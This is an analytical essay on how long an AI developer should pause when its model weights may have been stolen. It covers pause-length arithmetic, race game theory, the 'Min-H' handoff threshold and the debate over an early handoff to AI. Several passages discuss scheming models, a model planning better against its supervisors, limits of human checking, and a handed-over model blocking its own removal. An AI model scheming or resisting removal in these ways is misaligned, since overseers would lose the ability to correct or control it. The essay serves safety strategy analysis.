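| Monitoring systems in the leader's data centres | They protect people from the leader's models only, unless the rival installs them too |
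| An aligned successor meant to outrun competitors | Most of it is gone, though the successor can still help with defence |
| Unused lead for the AI after the handoff | None |

A leader that suspects theft therefore has a reason to shift its effort towards results it can give away. This makes the roadmap's option of staying paused and giving the results to whoever overtakes somewhat more attractive. The usual worry is that the overtaking company won't know how to apply the results to its own, different model. A thief at least starts with the model on which the leader developed them, though it may still not care to use them.

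The leader also has to publish early. In the worked example, a method the leader releases in the second month can still shape how the rival trains its next model, but if the leader saves the method for a final report in the sixth month, the rival will have already finished training.

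## How long should the leader pause if it cannot tell whether its model was copied?

In the worked example, the leader's margin is nine months if nobody has stolen its model and three months if a rival has a copy. A leader that can't tell still has to pick a date for resuming work. It can put a probability on theft, estimate the risk of each pause length in both cases, and choose the length with the lowest average risk. This works if the rival's behaviour is fixed, but rivals also react to what they know about each other, which published models of technology races are meant to capture.

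### Three months or nine

Let *p* be the probability that a rival has secretly copied the model. The calculation takes *p* as given and needs two more inputs, which are illustrations and not estimates. One is the chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for *T* months and then reaches the next dangerous level first:

Leader's risk = 0.10 + 0.40 × e^(−*T*/4)

Here e is about 2.72. The risk is 50% without a pause and falls towards 10%, quickly at first and then more slowly. The 10% is the risk that waiting cannot remove. Nobody has measured the real curve. The other input is the chance of catastrophe if the rival gets there first, which is 60% however long the leader pauses. It covers a careless rival that loses control of its AI and a hostile one that uses it to do harm.

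| Pause (months) | Risk without theft | Risk with theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.189 | 0.600 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.600 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The best pause is either three months or nine. For the first three months, the leader stays ahead whether or not its model was copied, so every extra week lowers the risk. If it pauses longer, a rival with a copy overtakes it. Extending the pause further doesn't make that loss worse, and if there was no theft, it keeps lowering the risk until month nine. After that, even a rival without a copy overtakes the leader.

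A six-month pause, the compromise between three and nine months, is worse than a nine-month pause unless theft is certain, because the leader runs the same risk and gets less research done. It is also worse than a three-month pause once *p* is above about 0.24.

Extending the pause from three months to nine lowers the risk by 14.7 percentage points if there was no theft and raises it by 31.1 points if there was. The two balance when

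*p* = 14.7 ÷ (14.7 + 31.1) = 0.32

The leader should pause for nine months if it thinks the probability of theft, *p*, is below the threshold, and for three months if it thinks *p* is above it. It doesn't need a precise value of *p* to make this choice.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be for the rival to get there first, and also on how much of the benefit the leader can get within the shorter pause. The table changes one assumption at a time. In the cases with different rivals, the margin is based on the number of chips the rival has relative to the leader.

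| Case | Shorter and longer pause (months) | Gain from the longer pause without theft (points) | Loss from it with theft (points) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 3 and 9 | 14.7 | 31.1 | 0.32 |
| Risk from the rival is 0.90 | 3 and 9 | 14.7 | 61.1 | 0.19 |
| Risk from the rival is 0.30 | 3 and 9 | 14.7 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| The rival has as many chips as the leader | 1 and 7 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 0.56 |
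| The rival has a sixteenth of the leader's chips | 7 and 13 | 5.4 | 43.0 | 0.11 |
| Research pays off sooner (*T*/1.5 in the formula) | 3 and 9 | 5.3 | 44.6 | 0.11 |

If the rival would be only slightly more dangerous than a leader that had paused for three months, being overtaken would add little danger, and the leader should nearly always take the longer pause. This could be true if the rival adopted the leader's alignment methods. But a leader that thinks a rival's victory would almost certainly be catastrophic should take the shorter pause, even if it thinks theft is fairly unlikely.

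A company may also count its own defeat as part of the harm. If it puts the harm at 0.90 where a neutral observer would put it at 0.60, it will give up the long pause at a much lower probability of theft. So two people who agree on *p* and on the value of the research can disagree about the pause because they feel differently about the rival.

The leader should tolerate a higher probability of theft before it cuts the pause short if the rival has as many chips as the leader than if it has a sixteenth as many, even though the larger rival is the more dangerous thief. Against the larger rival, the short pause is only one month, after which the leader's own risk is still 41%, so the leader has little to protect by choosing it. Against the smaller rival, the leader can get most of the benefit in the seven months it is sure of, so it has little reason to risk a pause six months longer.

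AI agents have so far done well at repairing known faults. If a pause mostly speeds up that work, most of its benefit may come early. In that case, the shorter pause is better unless theft is very unlikely.

### What it is worth to find out

At the threshold, a leader that doesn't know whether its model was stolen faces a 28.9% risk whether it pauses for three months or nine. If it knew, it would pause for three months after a theft and nine otherwise, and its average risk would be 18.9%. Knowing would therefore cut the risk by ten percentage points, about as much as pausing for three more months would if there were no danger of being overtaken.

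The information helps a leader less if it is already fairly sure whether its model was copied. It would cut the risk by about three percentage points at *p* = 0.10 and by about six at *p* = 0.60. Better security helps this leader only if it brings *p* below the threshold. Cutting *p* from 0.30 to 0.10 reduces the risk from 28% to 19%, but if *p* falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the three-month pause is still best and the risk does not change.

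Both pauses begin with the same three months, so the leader can search hard for signs of theft during that time and choose between them in month three. Suppose it has an even chance of detecting a theft by then, if one occurred. If it detects one, it ends the pause at once. Otherwise, it continues the pause to month nine. With this plan, the threshold rises from 0.32 to about 0.49, assuming there are no false alarms.

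The threshold rises because a search that finds no theft is evidence that the model was not copied. If the leader started with *p* = 0.40 and had an even chance of detecting a theft, three months without a sign of one should lower its estimate to 0.25. It can then continue the pause, which it would have had to end after three months if it had not searched. The search must finish early enough for the leader to act on the result. If the leader discovers the theft in month five, it can no longer regain its lead, because the rival reaches the next level that month and the leader still has two months of work to do.

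False alarms reduce the benefit of the search. If it also raised an alarm in 20% of cases without a theft, the threshold would be about 0.43. After an alarm, a leader that started at *p* = 0.40 should put the probability of theft at about 63% and end the pause, while one that started at 0.10 should put it at only 22% and continue the pause. Two companies that find the same odd entries in their access logs could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions if their initial estimates differed.

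### Why intermediate pauses become reasonable again

The six-month pause lost because the calculation assumed the leader knew both margins exactly. If a rival with a copy overtakes at exactly three months and a rival without one at exactly nine, a leader that has already paused past month three adds no danger by continuing to month nine. No leader could know its margins that well, because it would have to guess the rival's set-up time, the rival's chips and the distance to the next level.

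*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether countries would agree to a moratorium, suggests a better rule. Pausing should remain rational until a little more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the opponent. The paper's model leaves out uncertainty about how far ahead each side is, but the rule can include it. To do this, the leader should estimate each month how likely it is to lose the race that month.

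In the illustration, the first month of the pause lowers the leader's risk enough to be worth taking if the chance of losing the race by taking it is below 47%. That limit falls to 12% for the fourth month, 5% for the seventh, and 2% for the tenth, because later months bring less research benefit and a leader that has already made itself safer has more to lose by being overtaken.

If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere from one to five months after a theft, and anywhere from five to thirteen months without one, the averages are still three and nine months.

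| *p* | Best pause if the margins are exact (months) | Risk | Best pause if the margins are uncertain (months) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 19% | 5 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 29% | 3.9 | 34% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 29% | 2.5 | 38% |

The best pause now shortens gradually as theft becomes more likely, instead of dropping from nine months to three at a single point as it did before. At *p* = 0.33, a four-month pause is better than three or nine, and six months is better than nine. Even a leader that is almost sure nobody has copied its model should end its pause after about five months, because its head start might be shorter than it thinks. Much of the caution that people attribute to theft could therefore come from simply not knowing how far behind rivals are.

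The margins may also shrink during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a verified pause between countries, points out that compute keeps growing while both sides comply, so a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner even if the capability gap stays the same. If both sides' compute doubled every six months in the worked example, the margins would fall from 3 and 9 months to about 2.8 and 8.3. This change is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it always favours a shorter pause.

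The calculation also leaves out the risk that the leader's existing model escapes or causes harm during the pause. If that risk were large, every month of pause would add danger even without a rival.

### How rivals react to what they know

So far we have assumed that the rival has a fixed schedule and a fixed level of danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead decides how careful to be based on what it knows about the others. The model is simple enough to work through.

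Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 1 means that losing to that team would be as bad as a disaster.

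When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its nearest competitor allows:

Leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would give it a just under 30% chance of success. If it concedes, the leader has a 60% chance of success. The second team values the leader's success at half its own, so conceding is worth 0.3 and it has no reason to race. If enmity were 0.9, conceding would be worth only 0.06 and the second team would race. The leader would then have to lower its safety to 0.33 to stay ahead.

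Armstrong and colleagues' main result is that knowledge of capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ at 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both know both capabilities. Teams that know they are weak gamble on speed, and teams that know they are close take fewer precautions to get ahead of each other. When enmity is lower, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

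In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ compete, and

Chance that state 1 wins = e^(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one of their simulations, it becomes riskier when *m* rises above about 6.

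They illustrate the results with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength in long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later.

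Sputnik is the closer parallel to hidden theft. The United States moved slowly while it wrongly thought it had time, and hurried when it learned the truth.

### When one side has secretly drawn level

Several assumptions in these models fail after a hidden theft. Both models draw each side's capability independently, so a very capable team can infer that it is probably ahead and can therefore be careful. But a thief's capability depends on the leader's, so the leader can't infer from having a better AI that it is ahead if the rival has the same one.

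Both models also leave out differences in what the two sides know. After a hidden theft, the rival knows that both sides have the same AI model, while the leader still believes it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future work, though they cite an estimate that Soviet espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Each side in the models also chooses its safety level only once, whereas a leader that has paused can change its plan every week.

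The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* still gives an idea of what might happen. Suppose the leader believes the gap is 0.6 and enmity is 0.9, so it chooses a safety level of 0.67. A rival that has secretly caught up can win by choosing a safety level just below that. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster is only about a third. If the theft becomes public, both sides know the gap is zero, and the formula then gives a safety level of zero, which makes disaster certain.

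Luck makes this less extreme. If two states know they are level, the second model's equations give a safety level of 2 ÷ (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 56% if *m* is 5 and 78% if *m* is 10. Public discovery of the theft could therefore be very dangerous in a race that both sides expect to end soon.

In the pause calculation, by contrast, discovering the theft helps the leader because the leader can resume in time and the rival does not react. Both results can hold. The leader benefits most if it learns of the theft without the rival noticing, because it can then adjust its pause without starting a scramble. It loses that advantage if it accuses the rival publicly, though it may need to do so to get its government to act.

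The race models probably overstate how careful a secret thief can be, because they assume any team can be as careful as it likes if it accepts some delay. A real thief may not know what is wrong with the model it stole, and may lack the people to find out. The pause calculation therefore assumes a much higher risk for the rival than for a leader that has paused.

### Could the rival pause too?

A rival that catches up with the leader may wait instead of racing ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its competitor catches up. If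 the competitor catches up first, both firms wait for safety research to catch up and then advance with it.

If the rival caught up, the outcome would then be much less bad than the 60% risk in the illustration. But the result depends on how dangerous both firms think the technology is. When the danger is low relative to the profits from advancing, neither firm holds back. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Endless racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger is high. A rival that thinks its competitor exaggerates the danger will behave as if the danger were low.

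Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If firms see each other's models only some months after they are built, one firm can stop holding back and build a lead before the other responds. For example, if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a cheating firm gains three months of progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint lasts only if the delay is below some maximum. They suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. But an evaluator inside the leading firm can't see what a foreign thief is doing with the copy.

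The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) looks at firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can be self-enforcing, because one firm's stopping won't get the other to stop in time. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

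The leader has a reason to make its pause visible, because a rival that fears disaster may stop only if it can see that the leader has stopped. But a rival that wants to overtake will use the same information to decide when to sprint. A leader that doesn't know which kind of rival it has could show that it has paused without revealing how long the pause will last. The rival would then have to guess whether a sprint could succeed.

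### Does easy theft make racing less attractive?

Some people have worried that better security for model weights could encourage racing. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, the winner won't be the only one with the technology for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less bad. Strong security makes the outcome matter more, which gives both sides more reason to hurry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains a formal parallel to this argument. In its illustrative calibration, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. They would slow to that same pace without any rule if every company published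 its capability findings immediately.

They do so for two reasons. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer wins the commercial prize. Each company's research also advances all of them together, so each considers all the danger its research creates, not just a share. Gan measures the effect by the cut in cumulative hazard that a company requires before it will delay another month. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period, and a total of about 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing company requires a cut of 0.083, while one that shares everything requires only 0.0025.

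Theft differs from this ideal in ways that weaken the argument. It usually goes one way, so the thief gets the leader's progress without having to share its own. It also takes time, and Gan notes that a delay in publication restores part of the reward for being first. If the winner could gain a decisive advantage within weeks, a theft months later would not make winning much less attractive. Theft can also discourage racing only if the leader expects it. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, the thieves that most worry American companies.

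The opposite argument is that fear of theft shortens pauses. In the basic example, the best pause falls from nine months to three when *p* rises above 0.32, and a leader that knew its weights were secure could take the full nine. Security allows a longer pause once the leader has a dangerous model and is deciding when to resume. The worry about racing applies mostly earlier, when companies and governments are deciding how hard to compete for such a model, so both effects can occur in the same race.

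In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, easy theft can have two opposing effects on the leader's safety level. If it made losing half as bad, enmity would halve and the leader could be twice as careful with the same gap. But theft also closes the gap, and when the gap is zero, the formula gives a safety level of zero at any level of enmity. In the version with luck, halving enmity makes two rivals with no gap between them twice as careful, up to the maximum safety level.

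Theft of the leader's AI model could raise or lower the risk, depending on the rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model of when states deploy risky technology, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. With such a rival, theft adds to the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model in which a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies, so theft could reduce the risk there by closing the gap.

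On balance, these arguments don't give a leader planning a pause a good reason to leave its weights exposed. The leader already has the model, so any calming effect on the race to build it has mostly passed, but the leader could still lose its lead. The arguments are a better reason for governments to combine security with agreements that make losing the race less frightening.

### Two competitors who can't estimate each other

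An example from an online forum discussion shows how theft could start a race between companies that both misjudge their positions. Company X has a model that automates 90% of AI research and needs two further steps to reach superintelligence. At full speed, each step would take X about four months, and X is 80% confident that it will take between two and eight. X knows that Company Y has the same weights. Y has a fifth of the computing power, and the example assumes that each step takes it five times as long, or 20 months.

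On these central figures, X needs eight months and Y needs 40, so X could pause for 32 months and still win. But X knows less about Y than about itself, and its 80% range for each of Y's steps is 5 to 80 months. Y is just as unsure about X, and thinks each of X's steps could take from 1 to 16 months. Both sides can therefore imagine Y winning, and neither can verify a promise by the other to spend half its computing power on safety.

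If both of Y's steps take five months and both of X's take eight, Y finishes in ten months and X in sixteen, so X loses by six months even if it never pauses. If Y had not stolen the weights, it would first have needed 12 to 24 months to build a similar model, and X would have won by at least six months even in this bad case.

The bad case is less likely than the overlapping ranges suggest, because both companies start from the same model. If Y's steps take only five months each because the research turns out to be easy, X's steps will probably be quick too. If X's steps take two months each, X would finish both in four months while Y would need ten, so X could pause for six. X should worry mainly about anything that would speed up only Y, such as hidden chips or a better algorithm.

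X can therefore pause for longer by learning about Y's chips and methods, even if it can't reduce its uncertainty about how hard the next step is. If it takes the most pessimistic figure for each side, it will conclude that it has no time to pause, even though it may have many months.

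## At what level of capability should the leader slow down?

The *AI 2040* roadmap advises the leader to keep building stronger models until they reach a level called Min-H, short for "minimum handoff", and then pause. A Min-H model has enough general ability to take over AI research and safety work, provided that it is aligned and its developer fills a few particular gaps in its skills. The label covers only ability, so a Min-H model may still be scheming when the pause begins.

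By default, the leader spends most of its lead on the pause, then hands over to the model it already has during the pause, without first building a stronger one. It keeps the rest of its lead for after the handoff. Evidence of scheming is a reason to lengthen the pause, and evidence that competitors are close is a reason to shorten it.

Nobody knows how powerful a Min-H model would be. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the roadmap, guesses that it would speed up the labour that goes into AI research by 5 to 100 times, but says he is pretty uncertain. The range is wide because the model has to be good enough at every skill the handoff needs, including conceptual research, which models are usually worse at than programming. If models become good at conceptual research late, they will already be extraordinarily good at AI research when they reach Min-H, and a stolen copy will be far more useful to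 the thief.

A leader can try to lower the capability level at which it has to stop. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt recommends improving skills that would otherwise delay handing safety work to models and that AI companies might not prioritize, such as judgement on questions without clear answers. The roadmap suggests giving a model only what people knew in, say, 2005 and checking whether it comes up with ideas about AI strategy that make sense in hindsight. If such training works, models can take over safety work while they are still weaker in other respects. The training could also backfire, because a model that reasons better about hard questions may plan better against its supervisors.

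### What the leader gains by waiting

Better models do more safety research per month, and the leader has only so many months. The roadmap links the speed of safety research to the speed of capability research. In one of its estimates,

Speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research labour)^0.6

The exponent is below 1 because safety research is less well understood and its results are harder to check. When models make AI research labour three times as fast, which is roughly where the roadmap starts to treat scheming as a serious concern, the formula gives a 1.9-times speed-up for safety research. At 15 times, the roadmap's figure for AI that outperforms the best human programmers, the speed-up is 5.1 times. A month's pause at the later level therefore yields about 2.6 times as much safety research as a month's pause at the earlier one. The findings should also be more useful, because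 they concern a model closer to the ones that will be dangerous.

But the leader has to build the better model first, and then the rival can steal that one too. In the worked example, the rival has a quarter of the leader's chips and needs a month to set up its copy. Suppose Min-H is two months of full-speed work short of the next dangerous level, and the leader could stop there or four months earlier. The table assumes models speed up AI research labour by a factor of 3 at the earlier level and 15 at Min-H. It measures research in the months it would take people without AI.

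| Where the leader pauses | What the rival steals | Longest pause (months) | Safety research done (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the earlier level | The earlier model | 7 | 14 |
| At Min-H | The earlier model only | 7 | 36 |
| At Min-H | The Min-H model | 3 | 15 |

If the rival gets only the earlier model, waiting for Min-H is much better, because the leader has the same seven months and a more productive workforce. If the rival also steals the Min-H model, the leader loses four of those months and does about as much research as if it had stopped early. So a leader that continues to Min-H gains most if it can protect that model, even if it failed to protect the earlier one. If the rival has as many chips as the leader, theft leaves the leader one month at either level, but a month at Min-H is worth more.

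These figures hold only if people can keep up with the research. If the staff could absorb safety research at only three times the ordinary speed, the three months at Min-H would yield nine months' worth of it, and the earlier pause would be better.

The same limit is the roadmap's main reason for not going past Min-H. A smarter model would have to wait while people checked whether its research was correct, so the leader would take on more danger without getting more done. The roadmap allows an exception if the leader has a method it is confident would prevent scheming at higher levels, or if people can reliably supervise smarter models and get useful work out of them.

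Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to the handoff. Suppose one model works 20 times as fast as people and a stronger one works 500 times as fast. A job that would take people 20 months takes the first model a month and the second about a day. The stronger model therefore saves a month at most, compared with the several months people will already have spent preparing for the handoff. He also points out that, after the handoff, the weaker model can decide for itself whether to build a stronger successor.

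Waiting until Min-H to slow down makes sense only if getting there is much safer than going further. Under the roadmap, the leader accepts some extra danger on the way in exchange for more time at the level where research is most productive. If models become dangerous well before they become useful enough, the leader should stop sooner. A leader with an unusually long lead can pause once before Min-H and again on reaching it.

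A company may not stop at Min-H. The roadmap predicts that companies will go past it too quickly and will put off any deliberate handoff because keeping people involved sounds safer. Greenblatt shares this worry and warns that a company can use safety as an excuse to keep building stronger models. A leader that wants to stop at Min-H would therefore do well to choose the tests that define Min-H in advance, when it has less at stake in the result.

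### When slowing the leader slows the rival

The roadmap makes an exception for a leader with poor security. If Chinese developers advance mostly by taking American models and methods, the leader can slow down well before Min-H and lose almost none of its lead. The roadmap calls this "China match", which means moving only as fast as China would on its own.

Suppose the leader could reach Min-H in four months at full speed, and the rival would need 16 months using only its own ideas. If the leader hurries, it has a Min-H model in month 4, and the rival steals it and has it running in month 5. If the leader instead takes just under 16 months, it still gets there first and gains almost a year in which nobody has a Min-H model. Even if the available models speed up safety research only 1.9 times, that extra year yields about 23 months' worth of safety research, compared with 15 from a three-month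 pause at Min-H after a theft. The leader may never need to stop completely, or it may match the rival's pace until Min-H and pause there as well.

This only works if other domestic companies slow down too. If one of them could reach Min-H in seven months by its own work, the leader can stretch its four months to seven but not to 16. The roadmap therefore limits the recommendation to cases where domestic companies coordinate well.

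Kokotajlo made a similar argument for regulation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2026. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In the programme's summary of his view, Chinese progress "largely piggybacks on US progress", so slowing the United States slows China too. This shifts the emphasis from *AI 2040*, which begins its slowdown with an agreement between the two countries.

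The newsletter post *America First* reaches much the same conclusion from what the heads of American AI companies say about their Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers mainly copy the output of American models and release something similar soon afterwards, they may be racing only to keep up, and would not necessarily take the lead if public American models stopped improving. The executives have an interest in describing Chinese companies as copiers, but if they are right, the argument that slowing down would give China the lead is weaker.

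An older forum post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, treats the size of this effect as one of the main factors that determine the downside of American regulation. A comment on the post adds that China mostly doesn't need to steal anything, since some developers publish their research and share their models. A rival that learns this way would slow down when the leader does, and would slow down further if the leader stopped publishing.

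The evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models is mostly about how close they are to the lead, not how fast they would progress alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months. If so, Chinese companies might stall without American models to learn from, or they might continue at the same speed, 6.5 months further behind. In the second case, if the leader slowed down, its lead would shrink every month.

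A rival may also be behind by choice. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's argument that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy and concentrating on applications. If Chinese companies follow because it is cheaper than doing the research themselves, they could spend more on research once there was less to copy. They would stay behind only if they lacked the chips or people for that research.

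To match its rival's pace, the leader has to know how fast the rival would go without help, which nobody can observe directly. The rival's recent progress includes everything it borrowed, including the leader's own earlier work, so a leader that matched this progress would go faster than it needed to. It would learn more by slowing down a little and watching whether the rival's releases slowed too, though the result could be misleading if the rival develops its best models in secret.

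### When one theft is enough

Slowing down works against a rival that has to keep stealing the leader's models. If a stolen model can write programs and answer questions but can't do much to build its successor, the rival will need the next model when this one goes out of date. If the leader takes a year longer to build it, the rival has to wait the extra year or do the work itself.

A rival whose stolen model can already do AI research no longer depends on the leader's pace. In the example, the rival would need 16 months to reach Min-H on its own. If it steals the leader's current model, takes a month to set it up, and then works twice as fast, it would need eight more months and reach Min-H in month 9. A leader that still planned to arrive just before month 16 would get there almost seven months after the rival. If the copy made the rival four times as fast, the rival would reach Min-H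 in month 5, and the leader could slow down by only a month.

The two kinds of rival differ by degree. A thief could have used the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested to speed up its work if it had many good researchers. Without them, it might have had to steal again. A shortage of chips can also keep a rival dependent on theft, however capable its copy of the model is.

By definition, though, a Min-H model has the general ability to automate AI research. Anyone who steals one and has enough chips can keep advancing without the leader, so the argument for matching a rival's pace no longer holds at the capability level where the leader would pause under the roadmap. If the leader has gained a year by matching, it has to use part of that year to fix the security problem that made matching attractive. Otherwise, the rival steals the Min-H model at the start of the pause and overtakes the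 leader during it.

If thefts go undetected, the leader knows how capable its models are but not which of them the rival has, so it can't easily tell whether the rival could keep progressing without stealing again. It could test this by giving a small team each of its older versions, about as many chips as the rival has, and no access to later work, then measuring how fast the team improves the model. If the team makes little progress with a version, the leader can slow down even if that version has leaked. Once the leader builds a version that the team can improve quickly, it should assume that a single theft could let the rival progress on its own. It should then stop relying on the rival's need for further thefts unless it is confident that this version is secure.

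The test would be imperfect because the leader's staff remember much of the later work, and a government might give its own project better people or more chips. The leader would still learn more from it than from arguing about whether China copies its models, since China could copy this year's model but not the next.

### The case for an early handoff

Greenblatt argues that if people have to hand work over to AI in a hurry, they should do so when the AI is only slightly more capable than the work requires. He would prefer more time and says a rushed handoff carries huge risks. He favors a weaker model mostly because he expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme. Weaker models are also easier to supervise on a given task, and people have a better chance of recovering if one turns out to be hostile.

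He thinks the first systems to take over should be no more capable than top human experts. They might still run more than 30 times as fast as people, so they could make rapid progress without being smarter than those experts. Human experts disagree about what to do, but he guesses that judgement as good as theirs would be enough, perhaps if the AI systems combined several ways of thinking. One critic replied that experts rarely combine their views with those of people they disagree with, which suggests that they don't believe in this method.

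*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems are capable and powerful enough that they could plausibly take over the world if they tried. They hand over decisions when AI systems steer the overall course of society. People can hand over trust while still approving every important decision. In Greenblatt's plan, the company hands over both, because the AI systems develop their own successors and set the strategy.

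A reconstruction of the case on an online forum assumes that a reckless rival is three months from an intelligence explosion, and that dealing with this safely would take between 25 and 125 years of intellectual work at the usual human pace. To finish that work in three months, the leader would need its AI to work between 100 and 500 times as fast as people.

In the reconstruction, such speeds come from three factors. AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working day and night might add a factor of 3. Their product is between 1,500 and 3,000, so the systems could still reach a factor of 500 even if some of these estimates are too high.

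They could not do this if people checked everything closely. To be reasonably safe against a scheming model, people would have to follow its reasoning, read its research and learn its new methods, which is about as hard as doing the research. Better supervision methods might allow a tenfold speed-up, but probably not a hundredfold one. At ten times human speed, three months would produce two and a half years of work, a tenth of even the lower estimate. The leader can't close a gap that large by hiring more reviewers.

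The leader therefore has to drop close checking, which it can do only with a model it has good reason to trust. This favours the weakest model that can do the work, because training it takes less of the lead and leaves more time to test it before the handoff and use it afterwards.

Delay can also force the leader to use a stronger model than it wanted. With three months left and 25 years of work to do, its AI has to work 100 times as fast as people. After a month of testing, it has to work 150 times as fast, and after another month, 300. If the current model can't work that fast, the leader has to train a stronger one, which uses up more time and raises the required speed again.

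Supporters of an early handoff say possible theft strengthens their case, because the more skilled a stolen model is at AI research and hacking, the more its theft cuts the leader's lead. A known theft also brings the deadline forward. In the worked example, a rival with a stolen copy and as many chips as the leader leaves a margin of one month, and doing 25 years of work in that month requires a 300-fold speed-up.

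The first of these points is a good reason to stop building stronger models, but the leader can do that without handing over to the AI. Letting the AI run the leader's own company doesn't make a rival less dangerous. Greenblatt also says that by the time a model is good enough for a handoff, its theft would probably already do very great harm, and that developers should have robust defences by then. A slightly weaker Min-H model still gives the rival most of what it needs.

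The shorter deadline is a better argument, but its strength depends on how likely theft is. If a leader with nine months hands over after one because it fears theft, it gives up eight months of testing, and it gains nothing if nobody has stolen its model. If the model is scheming, theft makes a hasty handoff even more dangerous, because copies with the same hidden aims may then control both the leader's data centres and the rival's.

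### Replies to the case for an early handoff

A leader can't undo a handoff to a scheming model, because a model that controls the company's computers and trains its successors without supervision can prevent people from removing it. Someone who helped write *Types of Handoff to AIs* said in a comment that they want to be able to call plans to hand over as soon as possible "incredibly dangerous", given how little people know about alignment.

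Waiting leaves time for something else to avert a catastrophe. The rival might make a serious mistake, governments might agree to slow down, or an incident might persuade one of them to take drastic action. If the chance of such an event were 3% each month, the chance over six months would be about 17%. A catastrophe in the first month would remove that chance, so it is worse than one in the sixth, even if the same model causes both. This argument is strongest when the leader still has a comfortable lead, since a rival that overtakes it in the meantime can also cause an irreversible disaster.

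The conclusion also depends on guesses. If the necessary work would take people five years instead of 25, and the leader has six months instead of three, the AI needs only a tenfold speed-up. Close human checking might allow that, in which case the leader would not need to give up supervision. The reconstruction gives its estimate of decades as a "might be", and includes a warning not to treat its simple model as adding any rigour to Greenblatt's case.

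Kokotajlo thinks the work could take too long even for a workforce of fast AI researchers. He told 80,000 Hours that three months would be nowhere near enough to solve alignment, and that a year probably wouldn't be enough either. A developer might have to stop and start over several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes with a different design.

Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, aligned and thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. In three years, each would do 300 years of thinking, more than twice the upper estimate in the case for an early handoff. If he is right, AI systems that take over the research with three months left couldn't finish it in that time, so they would have to start by finding more time.

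Thinking speed also does little for experiments that must be done in order, so a factor of 500 is most believable for work that consists of reasoning and argument. People are worst at checking that kind of work, so they would find it hard to tell beforehand whether the AI was good at it.

More capable models may not be more likely to scheme. Many signs of scheming seem to come from careless grading and badly designed training tasks. If larger models learn more from each example, developers could train them on fewer tasks and have people design and grade each one more carefully. A somewhat stronger model might then be safer than the weakest one that could do the work. The leader would have to weigh that possible safety benefit against the extra time and the greater loss if someone stole the model.

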